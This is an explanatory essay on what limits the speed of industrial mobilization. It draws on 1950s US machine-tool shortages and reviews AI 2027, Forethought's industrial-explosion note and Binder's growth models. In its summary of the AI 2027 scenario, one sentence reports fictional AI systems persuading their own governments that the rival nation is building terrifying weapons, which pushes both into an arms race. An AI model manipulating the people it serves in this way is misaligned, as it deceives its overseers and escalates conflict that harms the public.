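# Skilled labor, machine tools and component lead times as limits on the speed of mobilization

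## What makes a shortage a binding constraint

Mobilization is a state's rapid shift of labor, factories and materials to weapons and the industry behind them. *Joint Mobilization Planning* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018) lists twelve interdependent resource areas that a mobilizing state has to organize, including manpower, transportation, legal authority and the industrial base. Money can usually be raised quickly. After 1939, and again after the Korean War began in June 1950, the United States ordered weapons much faster than its industry could find machinists, machines and parts that took a long time to make. Whether advanced AI would loosen such limits is now disputed, and much of the disagreement is about what kind of limit each one is.

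A shortage is a binding constraint when more of the missing input would raise total output now, while more of the other inputs would not. *Machine-Tool Shortages* (1952), a report by the Senate Select Committee on Small Business, describes a clear case. In March 1952 Westinghouse was trying to start production of the J-40, a jet engine for the Navy. The line needed 3,800 machine tools, which are powered machines, such as lathes, mills and grinders, that shape metal parts. Westinghouse had 2,000. Of the 1,800 still to come, 400 were critical, and an admiral testified that the company could not go into production without them, so delivery of the other 1,400 alone would not have started the line.

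Relieving one shortage tends to expose the next. Suppose a plant has enough tools for 50 engines a month, enough workers for 70 and enough alloy for 80. It can make only 50. If it doubles its tools, it can make 70, because it then runs out of workers first. Something like this happened with American aircraft. Engine production outpaced airframe production in the Second World War, but by 1952 engines were holding the airframes back. *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (Gropman, 1996) makes the same point about metals, since steel for engines was useless without aluminum for the airframes. Officials could miss the binding input. According to the trade magazine *American Machinist*, wartime officials were convinced that the country needed new plants and generally did not know that the buildings would be worthless without machine tools.

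The same idea applied to dates gives the critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps in a project, which sets its earliest finish date. GAO's *Ten Best Practices*, guidance from the American federal audit office, pairs it with "float", the time a step can slip before the finish date moves. In an invented example, a factory's building takes 12 months, its tools take 18, and training takes 6 months once both are ready, so the factory opens after 24 months. Finishing the building early would not make it open sooner. Getting the tools in 9 months instead of 18 would save only 6 months, because the building would then be the slow step. Real chains are longer. Time's *Tooling up for 44-54?*, a magazine article from 1942, traced the weapons then in use back to factories six months earlier, then to the opening of those factories in 1941, and then to the orders for their machine tools.

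### Queue time and processing time

Lead time is the time from order to delivery. It consists of queue time, when the order waits for a production slot, and processing time, when the producer designs, makes, tests and ships the item. In early 1952 a machine tool took 6 to 12 months to build, but the industry had unfilled orders equal to about 17 months of output. A parts maker in Birmingham, Alabama, could get no assurance of receiving a surface grinder in less than 15 months.

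The arithmetic behind such waits is known as Little's law. Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, write it as L = λW: the average number of items in a system equals the average rate at which they arrive, multiplied by the average time each one spends there. In a steady state orders come in as fast as finished goods go out, so for a factory the law becomes:

waiting time = orders outstanding / output per year

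A hypothetical manufacturer has 60 units on order and makes 20 a year, so a buyer who orders today waits three years. Even if each unit takes only four months to make, the wait is still three years, because W in the formula includes both the time in the queue (here 32 months) and the processing time (4 months).

Doubling output to 40 a year cuts the wait to 18 months. If a new method halves the processing time instead, the effect on the wait depends on which steps it shortens. If the two months saved come from paperwork, painting or shipping, output stays at 20 a year and the buyer gets the unit after 34 months instead of 36. If each unit now spends half as long at the scarce station, say a test stand, the stand can handle twice as many units, output doubles, and the wait falls to 18 months.

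In March 1952 Warner & Swasey, a Cleveland tool builder, had 2,982 tools on order and was building 213 a month. The formula gives 14 months to fill those orders, close to the company's own estimate of 15.

Mobilization is not a steady state, so the formula gives the wait only at a given moment. If the invented manufacturer receives 30 orders a year and ships 20, a buyer who orders one year later faces a wait of three and a half years. The wait can also shorten while the order book grows, if output grows faster. Between July 1951 and January 1952, American tool shipments rose from about $48 million a month to about $86 million, and the backlog fell from 23 months of output to 17. Multiplying each backlog by the monthly output at the time suggests that the order book grew from roughly $1.1 billion to $1.5 billion.

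Little's law holds regardless of the order in which a producer serves its customers, so when the units are identical, reordering the queue changes how long each customer waits but not the average wait. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1943) illustrates the limits of scheduling with valves, which one program needed for destroyer escorts and another for synthetic rubber plants. Even if each program scheduled its valves perfectly, the two schedules would still conflict at the manufacturer that supplied both.

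The order in which programs receive tools can nevertheless matter a great deal for finished weapons, because tools are useful in sets. Two engine lines that each have half their critical tools produce nothing, but giving all the tools to one line lets it run. During the Korean War the armed services had no common list of priorities until January 1952, about 18 months into the war. Harold Boyer, who oversaw aircraft production, told the senators that every program was therefore half tooled, with "nothing coming out the back door." Swan Bergstrom, the official in charge of machine tools, thought that a list one year earlier would have meant much more finished production, so on his account a good part of the delay could have been avoided without more machine tools.

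Setting priorities among military programs required agreement at least as much as analysis. The Under Secretary of the Air Force testified that the three services had tossed a coin to settle who picked first, though the chairman of the Munitions Board denied that the Joint Chiefs decided major problems that way. Ten years earlier, as Gropman recounts, so many programs had obtained the top rating, A-1, that officials added A-1-A above it, then a series of ratings from A-1-A to A-1-J, then an AA band above those, until the system broke down. An AI planner could produce a better ranking in an afternoon, but someone would still have to make the services accept it.

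### Four causes of a shortage

Orders can exceed output because a producer lacks skilled workers, machines or materials, or because it could expand but is afraid to. Intelligence has very different effects on these causes.

The shortage of skill looks like the most promising one for AI to ease. Warner & Swasey had 600 production workers in June 1950 and hired nearly 1,000 people in the second half of that year. Efficiency fell by more than a third, and the company blamed the shortage of experienced workers to train the new ones. AI might supply much of that instruction, but instruction would not have kept people in their jobs. Bullard, a Connecticut tool builder, hired about 2,870 workers in fourteen months and lost about 1,470. How well novices can carry out good advice by hand would also need to be tested.

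When machines are short, intelligence can help planners find idle ones, substitute one type for another, or redesign the product to need fewer. All three happened in 1952. The government had given surplus tools to schools after 1945, and one Florida high school had a lathe still crated in a shed. By May 1952 a federal search had located 2,681 such machines and assigned 397 to defense contractors or the Department of Defense. The Air Force alone wanted about 40,000 tools for 1952 and 1953, so even a much better search of the schools would have met only a small part of the need.

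Redesign promised more but took longer. Giant forging presses could form aircraft parts that plants otherwise had to cut from solid metal, which would have freed many machine tools. The Air Force had urged such a program as early as 1942. The government authorized 17 presses about a decade later, and expected the first to be ready for testing in late 1953 and the last by late 1954 or early 1955.

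Of the testimony the senators heard, that of Clay Bedford, an adviser to the Secretary of Defense, best supports intelligence as a remedy. He attributed the lag in defense production mainly to neglected process engineering, which is working out how to make a product that has already been designed. Firms were doing that work while starting production, so they ordered their tools late and had to wait for them. If he was right, neglected engineering caused much of the apparent shortage of machines. An Air Force general who testified at the same hearings put more weight on the complexity of the tools and the time needed to build them. The two accounts are compatible, since better engineering lets firms order tools earlier but doesn't shorten the time needed to build them. Special tools must also be designed first, and Time's *Production*, an article on a Cincinnati tool builder, reported that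 design and building each took months. AI has an obvious use in designing the tools, but it is doubtful how much it could speed up building them.

When materials are short, planners can forecast the shortfall and reallocate supply. Before the United States entered the Second World War, military planners estimated that a four-million-person army would need 25,000 tons of copper in its first two years, but the true figure was nearly 1 million. With a sound estimate, officials would have known much sooner how much copper they had to take from other users or produce. Officials can reallocate materials by giving some users priority. After tool builders received the same priority as military and atomic programs in December 1951, Bullard obtained 99 percent of the carbon steel it had first requested for the quarter and 116 percent of the alloy steel, which left less for everyone else.

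The last cause, and the easiest to overlook, is producers' reluctance to expand. A producer may have access to the people, machines and metal it needs and still decline to expand because it expects to be stuck with empty factories afterwards. American businessmen hesitated in 1940 because there might be no war. Tool builders had better reasons to hesitate in 1950, because after 1945 the government had sold off surplus machine tools at about 20 cents on the dollar, which destroyed the market for new ones for years. Then in January 1951 the government froze prices at recent levels, although a tool took up to a year to build and costs were rising.

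Machine tool builders also could not rely on the orders they had. In September 1951 the government contracted for 757 large lathes of a Bullard design, to be built by General Motors' Fisher Body division. The Air Force wrote that it would take every machine of the type that could be made. Two months later Bullard could find no contractor who needed one. The government canceled the contract in February 1952, a few weeks before the first delivery.

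Better forecasting helps a little with this kind of fear, but the builders could not forecast what the government itself would do. The remedy was for the government to commit itself through price relief, tax allowances, and more than $1 billion of "pool orders", which it placed ahead of private buyers. The industry had asked for help in September 1950, but most of it came in or after the summer of 1951. Shipments nearly doubled in the following six months. Extra steel, draft deferments and new tools arrived in the same period, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from reassuring the builders. The Senate Select Committee on Small Business called the delay a major error and judged the whole shortage avoidable. That seems too strong, because part of the shortage was due to the time needed to build the tools.

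### Machine tools that make machine tools

Unlike tanks and jet engines, machine tools are needed to make more of their own kind. Time's *Manufacturing* called machine tools the first American industry to earn the name of bottleneck in the Second World War. In 1952 the industry consisted of about 300 companies, and in normal times their combined annual sales roughly matched one month's sales at a single large car maker. To grow, the industry has to use part of its capacity to equip its own plants. In August 1951 the government gave tool builders first call on new machine tools for this purpose, which left fewer for other users such as engine plants.

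An example with invented numbers shows how many tools customers give up at first when the industry keeps some for itself. Suppose an industry owns 1,000 tools and makes 100 new ones a month, one for every ten it has. If it sells them all, customers get 100 a month indefinitely. If it keeps half, its stock grows by 5 percent a month, which gives a doubling time (the time in which output or capacity grows by a factor of two) of about 14 months. Over the first year customers receive about 800 tools instead of 1,200. If the industry then sells everything, it delivers about 180 a month, and by about month 17 customers have received as many tools as they would have if it had kept none. This assumes that each new tool goes to work the month after it is made, with a trained worker to run it. Tools actually take 6 to 12 months to build, so customers would catch up considerably later, and a government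 that expects to fight within the year might reasonably prefer that the industry sell all its tools now.

Machine-tool builders need machine tools to expand production, but they can use some that others already own. By early 1952, some 1,200 subcontractors, many of them firms that had lost civilian work, were producing more than a fifth of American machine-tool output. The Navy also lent the builders idle machines. A country with a large metalworking industry can therefore begin to expand machine-tool output without first building more machine tools, though the builders said that close tolerances restricted what they could subcontract.

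AGI here means AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. It could plausibly have written the missing priority list, corrected the copper estimate, done the process engineering on time and coached the thousand new workers at Warner & Swasey. But cognitive work alone could not have raised output from 213 tools a month to 426. If AGI supplied unlimited planning and instruction, which delays would remain, and how long would they last?

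## The case that AI direction and robots remove the bottlenecks

Some forecasters expect most of the delays to disappear within months, or a few years at most. They think AI would both plan and direct physical work, first by instructing people and later by controlling robots, and that most of the early output would go into building more factories. The best-known version is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, released with four co-authors in April 2025. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar give more of the arithmetic in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI. They call it a rough research note and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions.

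### The buildup of 2028

The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI system Agent-5 is far better than the best humans in every field by mid-2028. A Chinese rival has a weaker system. Each AI persuades its own country that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both begin to arm.

Both governments create special economic zones for new factories and laboratories, where AI does the central planning and the authorities waive red tape. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI move there for very high pay and a share of the equity. Most have presumably never built a factory, so they work as AI-directed labor, with Agent-5 giving them detailed, step-by-step instructions for physical tasks through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Experienced builders would need the instructions too, because Agent-5's designs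 are generations ahead of anything they have worked on.

The workers convert existing factories to make many kinds of robots. The robots help build better factories, which make better robots. Some of the output is consumer goods and some is weapons, but most of it is further manufacturing capacity. By the end of 2028 the zones make a million robots a month. Deloitte, a consultancy, expected the world's installed industrial robots to number up to 5.5 million by 2026, so the zones would match that total in under six months. They would also need precision gears in quantities that nobody makes today. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that the supply of these gears currently limits humanoid robot production to roughly 500,000 a year.

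A government could suspend its rules inside the zones without changing them for the whole country, because the zones are separate places. In The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), Kokotajlo said that if things went well, most people's lives might change little while nearby zones full of robot factories made everything they needed.

The plan addresses each kind of shortage that held up American production in 1952. Each novice gets an expert instructor, and pay and equity give novices a reason to stay, which Bullard's recruits evidently lacked. Machines come from converted factories and from trade with the ordinary economy. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect this trade to matter most early on, when the zones can buy up a great deal of existing equipment. Metal comes from existing mines at first, and they expect AI to find new deposits, and new ways to work them, before the zones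 need more than those mines can supply. Trillions of dollars of investment and an arms race would greatly reduce producers' fear of being left with empty factories.

AI could also pick weapons that industry can make quickly. Kokotajlo and Lifland's ideas include undersea drones to follow enemy submarines, of which perhaps a few thousand would be enough, and small attack drones that need no radio signal. They also include AI for intelligence analysis and military command, which would need hardly any new factories. A country could get these without waiting in the queue for jet engines. This seems to be one of the better arguments for the view, since choosing such weapons avoids some shortages instead of having to remove them.

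AI 2027 acknowledges that some humans are still better than Agent-5 at niche skills for a short period in mid-2028, because Agent-5 has only a few months of practical experience in most professions. The scenario predicts that Agent-5 will catch up quickly, since it has read everything and learns faster than people do.

### Five times the speed of the Second World War

The scenario's buildup is modeled on the conversion of civilian industry in the Second World War, "except faster because superintelligences are directing and managing the whole process". Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that it would go about five times as fast as the wartime conversion. They call this a reasonable guess that allows for bottlenecks and assumes a million superintelligences run the process, but they say they are very uncertain. They do not break the conversion into steps or estimate how long each would take. The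 scenario as a whole was not meant as a central estimate, since 2027 was the authors' single most likely date for AGI and their medians were somewhat later.

In the story, the zones have about half a year to reach a million robots a month. Six months at five times the wartime speed corresponds to 30 wartime months, roughly the period from mid-1940 to the end of 1942 when American car makers switched to making weapons. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of those months went on decisions, design, contracts and training, and 10 on building tools, moving machines and putting up walls. If AI eliminated the first 20 months, the conversion would still take 10 months, only three times the wartime speed. To finish in six months, the zones would also have to do the physical work in three-fifths of the time.

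The obvious difficulty is getting machine tools. If one still took 6 to 12 months to build, as in 1952, a factory that discovered in July 2028 that it lacked a critical tool, and could not find one second-hand, would be unlikely to start production before the new year. So the scenario depends on converted factories already having nearly all the machines they need, or on designs that can be made with the machines they have. Superintelligent engineers might be very good at producing such designs, but the scenario does not include a worked example.

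Other holders of the view expect a slower start. The AI Futures Project refers readers to a section on the growth of the robot economy in an earlier Forethought paper, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), and says it basically agrees with that section. There, too, AI designs the robots and manages the people who build them. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects a relatively gradual start because the first advanced robots would require human help. It compares the dexterity of general-purpose robots in 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person. Davidson and Hadshar go further and write that even after someone develops a perfect humanoid robot, "it will take years before we produce millions", which is hard to reconcile with producing a million a month after half a year.

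### Tenfold output from AI-directed labor

In Forethought's note, Davidson and Hadshar divide the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, robots replace the workers, until a network of factories can make all its own machines without human labor. The third is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things and might copy themselves within days or weeks. They cite fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which need about six weeks, as evidence that such speeds are possible.

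AI-directed labor comes first because it needs better AI but not better robots. Workers would carry cameras and microphones, and AI would use the recordings to advise each person in real time, improve the whole factory's process, and adjust the plans of large projects as work progressed. Davidson and Hadshar think this could in principle spread quite quickly, though the pace would depend on regulation and on how readily people adapt. They estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years.

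| Factor | Estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2x | American laborers earn $13 to $26 an hour; the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the mean |
| Better-run organizations | about 3x | Top firms are about three times as productive as the mean |
| More manual workers | about 2x | People leave cognitive jobs for manual ones |
| Total | about 10x | 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which the authors give as about 10 |

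The first factor has the best evidence. One study of mostly manual jobs implies that a worker three standard deviations above the mean, roughly the best in 700, produces 1.6 times as much as the average worker, and another implies 1.9 times. Doubling output per worker would therefore require nearly everyone to perform like the best person in several hundred. AI could pass on that person's knowledge through an earpiece, but not the manual skill and stamina that also contribute to their output.

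The pay gap adds little evidence, because wages differ between regions for the same work. A laborer who runs an excavator also earns more than one with a shovel largely because of the excavator. The factor may be too low, since the calculation assumes that performance follows a normal distribution. If a few workers are many times better than the rest, copying their methods would gain more. AI might also find methods that no worker has thought of.

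The threefold gain from better organization is the largest factor and probably the least well supported. Suppose one firm makes 30 valves per worker-hour on new machines while another makes 10 on old ones. If AI gave the second firm all of the first's management methods, it would still have the old machines. A firm may also look more productive because it sells something more valuable. If two shops cut the same amount of metal per hour, but one makes aircraft fittings and the other makes garden gates, the aircraft supplier will normally show far more value per worker. Economists can adjust for how much equipment a firm has, but it is harder to adjust for the equipment's quality and the prices the firm charges.

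Davidson and Hadshar partly corrected for this problem. For firms, they used a gap of two standard deviations instead of three because, they reasoned, AI without advanced robotics could not quickly improve things like equipment quality. The correction is sensible, but there is no evidence that it is the right size. The first two factors also overlap. Good firms are productive partly because they employ good workers, so multiplying a gain for workers by a gain for firms counts some of the same advantage twice.

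Doubling the number of manual workers raises output only if there are machines for them to use. Rapid hiring can also lower efficiency, as it did at Warner & Swasey, although better instruction would presumably have prevented some of that. A rich country might have enough office workers to double its manual workforce, but in most of the world manual workers already far outnumber office workers.

A hypothetical plant illustrates how much more existing machines could produce. It has 100 machine tools and runs one eight-hour shift. The machines cut metal 60 percent of that time and stand idle the rest while workers set them up, look for parts or correct mistakes. If AI direction raises the share to 85 percent, output grows by about 40 percent. If former office workers then staff two more shifts, the plant makes a little over four times as much as before with the same 100 machines. But a plant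 that already runs three shifts would gain only the 40 percent from AI direction.

In a mobilization, the plants that hold up everyone else are likely to be running day and night already, so the gain would tend to be smallest there. It could be much larger in work that needs many workers and few scarce machines, such as digging foundations, laying pipe or clearing a site. A tenfold gain is therefore conceivable for some kinds of construction but looks far too high for precision manufacturing. When the paper later estimates how much AI control would speed up the making of new factories and machines, it uses a lower factor of two to four, because the sixfold gain implied by better workers and better firms "seems aggressive".

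### How quickly robots could make more robots

People can work only so efficiently, so growth beyond that one-time gain would have to come from robots. The speed of that growth would depend on how long the robots and their factories took to double in number. According to Davidson and Hadshar, the latest doubling of the world's robots took six years. They estimate that a doubling would take about a year with today's physical technology and abundant, cheap AI to control it, and they reach this figure in two ways.

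The first way compares what factories produce with what they are worth:

doubling time = value of physical capital / value added per year

In 2022 American manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value with about $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note has "billions", evidently by mistake). If all of that value went into new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, but Davidson and Hadshar treat this as a small factor. The ratio also leaves out human labor, very roughly half the cost, but they think running the factories day and night would more than make up for that. They then apply the two- to fourfold gain from AI control, which shortens the doubling time to between six months and one year.

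The weak point is the assumption that all manufacturing output could become manufacturing capital. The $2.6 trillion includes goods such as breakfast cereal and medicines, and the plants that make them cannot make lathes. The $5.4 trillion leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that factories depend on. The ratio shows what a well-balanced industrial economy might do once rebuilt for the purpose, but leaves out the time needed to rebuild it.

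The second way is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for its own construction. The calculation assumes the sudden arrival of robots that cost what robots cost today and do every physical task as well as a person. An American manual laborer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night would do three times as much, and expert control would double that, so it would earn $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

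Davidson and Hadshar consider five months too short. The $100,000 price covers only the use of an existing factory whose cost is spread over, say, ten years. If the robots had to double every two years, each generation would need its own new factories and would have to pay for them within those two years, so the factory part of the price would be five times as high. Even if the whole $100,000 were factory cost, the robot would then cost $500,000 and earn $480,000 in two years, roughly breaking even. A five-month doubling would require building factories in weeks, which would cost far more. These corrections bring the estimate to between one and two years. Replacing paid engineers and managers with free AI labor might halve it, to about a year or less. They reasonably put less weight on this method than on the first, because no robot on sale for $100,000 can do what the imaginary one does.

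The note is also not quite consistent about the doubling time, which is on the order of a year in the main text but "a few years, rather than months or decades" at the end of the appendix that contains the calculations. As supporting evidence, it cites solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which have each doubled about every two years at some stage.

Kokotajlo and Lifland arrive at a similar speed by comparing a car factory's weight with the weight of the cars it makes. Tesla's Shanghai factory has 4.5 million square feet of floor space. At the Empire State Building's weight per square foot (365,000 tons over 2.77 million square feet), it would weigh just under 600,000 tons. It makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, so it produces its own weight in less than five months. They claim only that this takes less than a year. The comparison omits the steel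 mills, battery plants and chip factories that supply the parts, and a ton of car is much easier to make than a ton of precision grinding machine. In their story, the zones would double in about a year on their own, and faster with trade. Overall growth speeds up about thirtyfold, which would shorten a twenty-year doubling to between seven and eight months.

Growth could also accelerate as robots became cheaper. From the history of other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. In a middle case of three doublings, with an initial doubling time of one year, the number of robots grows eightfold in three years and eightfold again in the next year and a half. A government that needed weapons within two years would see almost none of this acceleration, so conversion and AI-directed labor would matter much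 more to it than self-replicating robots.

### Later writing by the same forecasters

Since 2025 both groups have changed their dates more than their account of factories. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) wrote that he and Lifland expected AI to automate software engineering about a year and a half sooner than they had three months earlier. Kokotajlo's median moved to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. Both dates are still later than in the scenario, and according to the update, events have been moving roughly 65 percent as fast as the scenario described. If the scenario's industrial buildup were slowed in the same proportion, it would reach a million robots a month around the beginning of 2031 instead of the end of 2028.

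*AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes what the team thinks governments should do. In the plan, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Even with this delay, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan has "economic growth roughly doubling every year", which presumably means that the economy doubles in size each year, and only 8 percent of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s. The team thus appears to believe that yearly doubling doesn't require superintelligence. But Scott Alexander, a co-author of the 2025 scenario, calls the plan a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), so its growth figures are weaker evidence of what the team expects than a forecast would be.

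Davidson has kept the three stages in his work at Forethought. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, he and the philosopher Will MacAskill go through them again and discuss the case for weekly doubling times and the limits that natural resources might set. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) supports the yearly figure with a more careful method, using data on American industry to argue that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. Like Davidson and Hadshar's figure, Binder's describes how fast such an economy would grow once it existed.

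## The case that shortages delay the buildout by a few years

The United States makes plenty of consumer goods but few robots, and it would have to build far more machinery before an automated economy could double every year. Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimates that even if AI and robots could do every job from the first day, electricity output would take about four years to double, then about two years to double again. On this view, shortages delay the buildout by a few years, and afterwards it grows about as fast as Davidson and Hadshar expect.

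The calculations come from *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts in which Binder works out the top speed of a fully automated economy and how long today's economy would take to reach it. For both, he assumes that industries keep their 2017 production methods, except that machines replace the workers. He drops that assumption in a later part of the series.

### How fast an automated economy could grow

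An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry to produce its goods. The entry for aluminum, for example, might list the ore, electricity and machining that go into it. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and according to Binder he came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used it to study how fast industry could mobilize again for a war with the Soviet Union. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry owns.

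The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. In an imaginary economy with only two industries, steel and machines, making $1 of machines a year uses up 50 cents of steel and requires $1 of machines already in place. Making $1 of steel a year requires $2 of machines in place. If the economy has $200 of machines, split evenly between the two industries, it makes $50 of steel and $100 of new machines a year, and the machine builders use all the steel. The new machines equal half the existing stock, so the economy can grow at 50 percent a year as long as it keeps this split. Any other split would mean slower growth, because steel would either pile up or run short.

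For hundreds of industries, the condition is:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists each industry's annual output, and g is the growth rate. Per dollar of output, A gives the materials each industry uses up, D the worn-out capital it must replace, and B the capital it needs in place. The equation divides all output among materials, replacements and new capital, leaving nothing for people to consume. The von Neumann growth rate is the largest g for which some mix of industries satisfies the equation. In the two-industry economy, where nothing wears out, this rate is 0.5.

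In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder applies this to 398 American industries and adds two more, one that makes robots and one that runs data centers. He gets about 0.56 a year if plants keep their present hours, and 0.79 if they run day and night with stops for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. At a constant growth rate,

doubling time = ln 2 / g

where ln 2 is about 0.693. The rate of 0.56 therefore means a doubling time of 1.24 years, or about 15 months, and 0.79 means 0.88 years, or between 10 and 11 months. The estimate for robots from Forethought was also about a year.

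The cost of the robots makes little difference to the growth rate. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot body that works almost nonstop and replaces about four full-time workers. If labor cost nothing, the rate of 0.79 would rise only to 0.85. If robots and computing cost ten times what he assumes, it would fall to 0.46, and output would still double in a year and a half. The main limit on growth is how fast factories and machines can produce more factories and machines. Binder finds similar rates for other rich countries. He could not find reliable data for China, but expects its rate to be somewhat higher because its industry relies more on labor and less on capital.

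To grow this fast, the country would need a very different mix of industries. Machinery would rise from 1.1 percent of American output today to about 17 percent in the fastest-growing mix, and basic metals such as steel would rise from 0.6 percent to 6.7 percent. Binder warns against taking these shares too literally, since prices would change a great deal. Even so, the gap is so large that the economy could not grow at anything like 0.79 in its first year.

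### A formula for the first doubling

Binder first estimates the delay with a simple model. Suppose investors build a fully automated sector next to the existing economy, which keeps producing Y dollars of output a year. They spend a share s of that output on machines and buildings for the new sector. The new sector also reinvests everything it makes, so on its own its capital, K, would grow at the rate g. Together:

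dK/dt = gK + sY

If the sector starts with nothing, then after t years its capital is:

K = (sY / g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the new sector makes as much as the old economy. If one dollar of yearly output takes v dollars of capital, the new sector needs K = vY to get there. Solving for the time gives:

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gv/s)

About 13 percent of American GDP goes into equipment, buildings and housing, and Binder treats this as a rough ceiling on s. With g = 0.56 and v = 3, a plausible ratio for the United States, gv/s is about 12.9, so ln(1 + gv/s)/g is 2.63/0.56, or 4.7 years. Binder gives about five years if investors put in 13 percent of GDP and about twelve if they put in only 0.1 percent. With g = 0.6, the formula gives 4.5 and 12.5 years, reasonably close to his figures.

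Because the investment share s is inside a logarithm, doubling it to 26 percent would shorten the 4.7 years only to 3.6. Doubling the growth rate would shorten them to 2.9, so a government would gain more from factories that reproduce twice as fast than from twice the budget.

The formula is too optimistic because it assumes investors can buy exactly the machines they want from the old economy. Part of the 13 percent is housing, and housebuilders cannot make lathes, so the length of the buildout depends on what each industry can produce.

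### Which industries hold up the rest

Binder's fuller model covers 71 industries, because the calculation with 398 industries was too slow to be practical. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to put new capital. No industry can produce more than its installed capital allows. The model assumes that consumption and foreign trade stay as they are today.

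A country planning far enough ahead should first move toward the fastest-growing mix of industries, then switch near the end to making the goods it wants. The best path is nearly the same whether it wants electricity or shoes. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, after the driver who goes out of the way to reach a fast road. A state preparing for a long war would therefore build machinery first and weapons later.

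In the model, machinery and basic metals double within months. They start out tiny compared with what rapid growth requires, so the planner can redirect a lot of resources to them. Construction grows somewhat more slowly. Utilities, which Binder uses to measure energy production, are the slowest of the industries that matter for growth because they are already large and need a lot of capital to expand.

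| Electricity output compared with today | Plants keep present hours | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

In the two-industry economy, the first doubling is the slowest because few of the machines start out making other machines. Suppose the economy still has $200 of machines, but $160 of them make consumer goods and only $40 make steel and more machines. If all new machines go into steel and machine making, that part grows at 50 percent a year, and the total stock takes about 3.6 years to reach $400. It then takes only about two more years to reach $800, because by then most of the machines are helping to make others.

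The supply of robots does not limit growth in this model. With plants running day and night, the model has about 20 million robots around the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder notes that the early numbers are broadly in line with Epoch AI's forecasts. Robot production grows much faster in AI 2027, where the zones make a million robots a month after half a year. Even if output stayed at that rate, they would pass 20 million robots a little over two years after the start.

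A late start would also matter less at first than the yearly doubling suggests. Binder points out that a two-year lead means four times the production when an economy doubles every year. In his transition model, though, a country two years into its buildout would not yet have doubled its electricity. Its lead in machinery would be much larger, and for a state that wants weapons soon, machinery may matter more than electricity.

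The planner makes no mistakes, and it does not have to deal with rival services that settle priorities by coin toss or manufacturers who fear being left with empty factories. The 2.4 or 4.3 years are therefore all time needed to build physical capacity with present methods, and better scheduling could not shorten them. Real governments and investors would presumably take longer. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an episode of Forethought's podcast. A reader who reposted the interview commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion to be possible but "say very little about its likelihood."

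Binder acknowledges that investors might take a while to redirect their money and that the first automated construction crews would be slower than later ones. But the economy may already have shifted toward automation and capital goods by the time AGI arrives, which would shorten the transition. He left out both the delays and the earlier shift because he thought them at least as uncertain as the construction times. He also expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Factories might employ more people for a while.

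The gain from running day and night may be overstated. Binder's figures for operating hours are averages over whole industries, and the busiest plants would gain the least from longer hours, as they would from AI direction. The 4.3-year case may be more accurate for those plants.

### Why dismantling and saving help so little

The United States already owns about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, some of which could be taken apart for components. Binder let the planner demolish capital in one industry and reuse its components in another. Even when he assumed an unrealistically high rate of recovery, this sped up the growth of electricity by a few months at most. Much of the stock is housing, which contains little that a factory can use, and people still need most of what the rest produces.

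Converting factories can greatly increase weapons production in the first year while adding very little to the growth of the whole economy, which is what Binder measured. A converted car plant, for example, could make a great many drones but adds nothing to the electricity supply. AI 2027 relies heavily on converted factories, so Binder's result doesn't refute it.

Raising the saving rate, the share of output that goes into new and replacement capital instead of consumption, also helps only up to a point. With plants running day and night, raising it from 30 to 50 percent shortens the first doubling of electricity from 3.8 years to 2.6. Above about 70 percent, more saving makes no difference, because the industries that make capital goods cannot expand any faster. If households gave up restaurant meals, for example, that would free ovens and dining rooms, which can't be used to make lathes.

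A government at war could ration household electricity and send the power to factories, so it would need fewer new power stations in the first years. Binder did not model this option; his planner has to keep consumption at today's level or higher. He did let households put off buying durable goods, but the effect was negligible because these goods make up less than 2 percent of consumption. Rationing electricity could free much more of what factories need, so his figures may overstate how long a mobilizing state would have to wait for power.

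### Construction lags

In the model so far, new factories start producing as soon as the planner pays for them. To correct this, Binder adds the same delay between investment and production in all 71 industries.

| Share of output saved | No delay | Half a year | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30 percent | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

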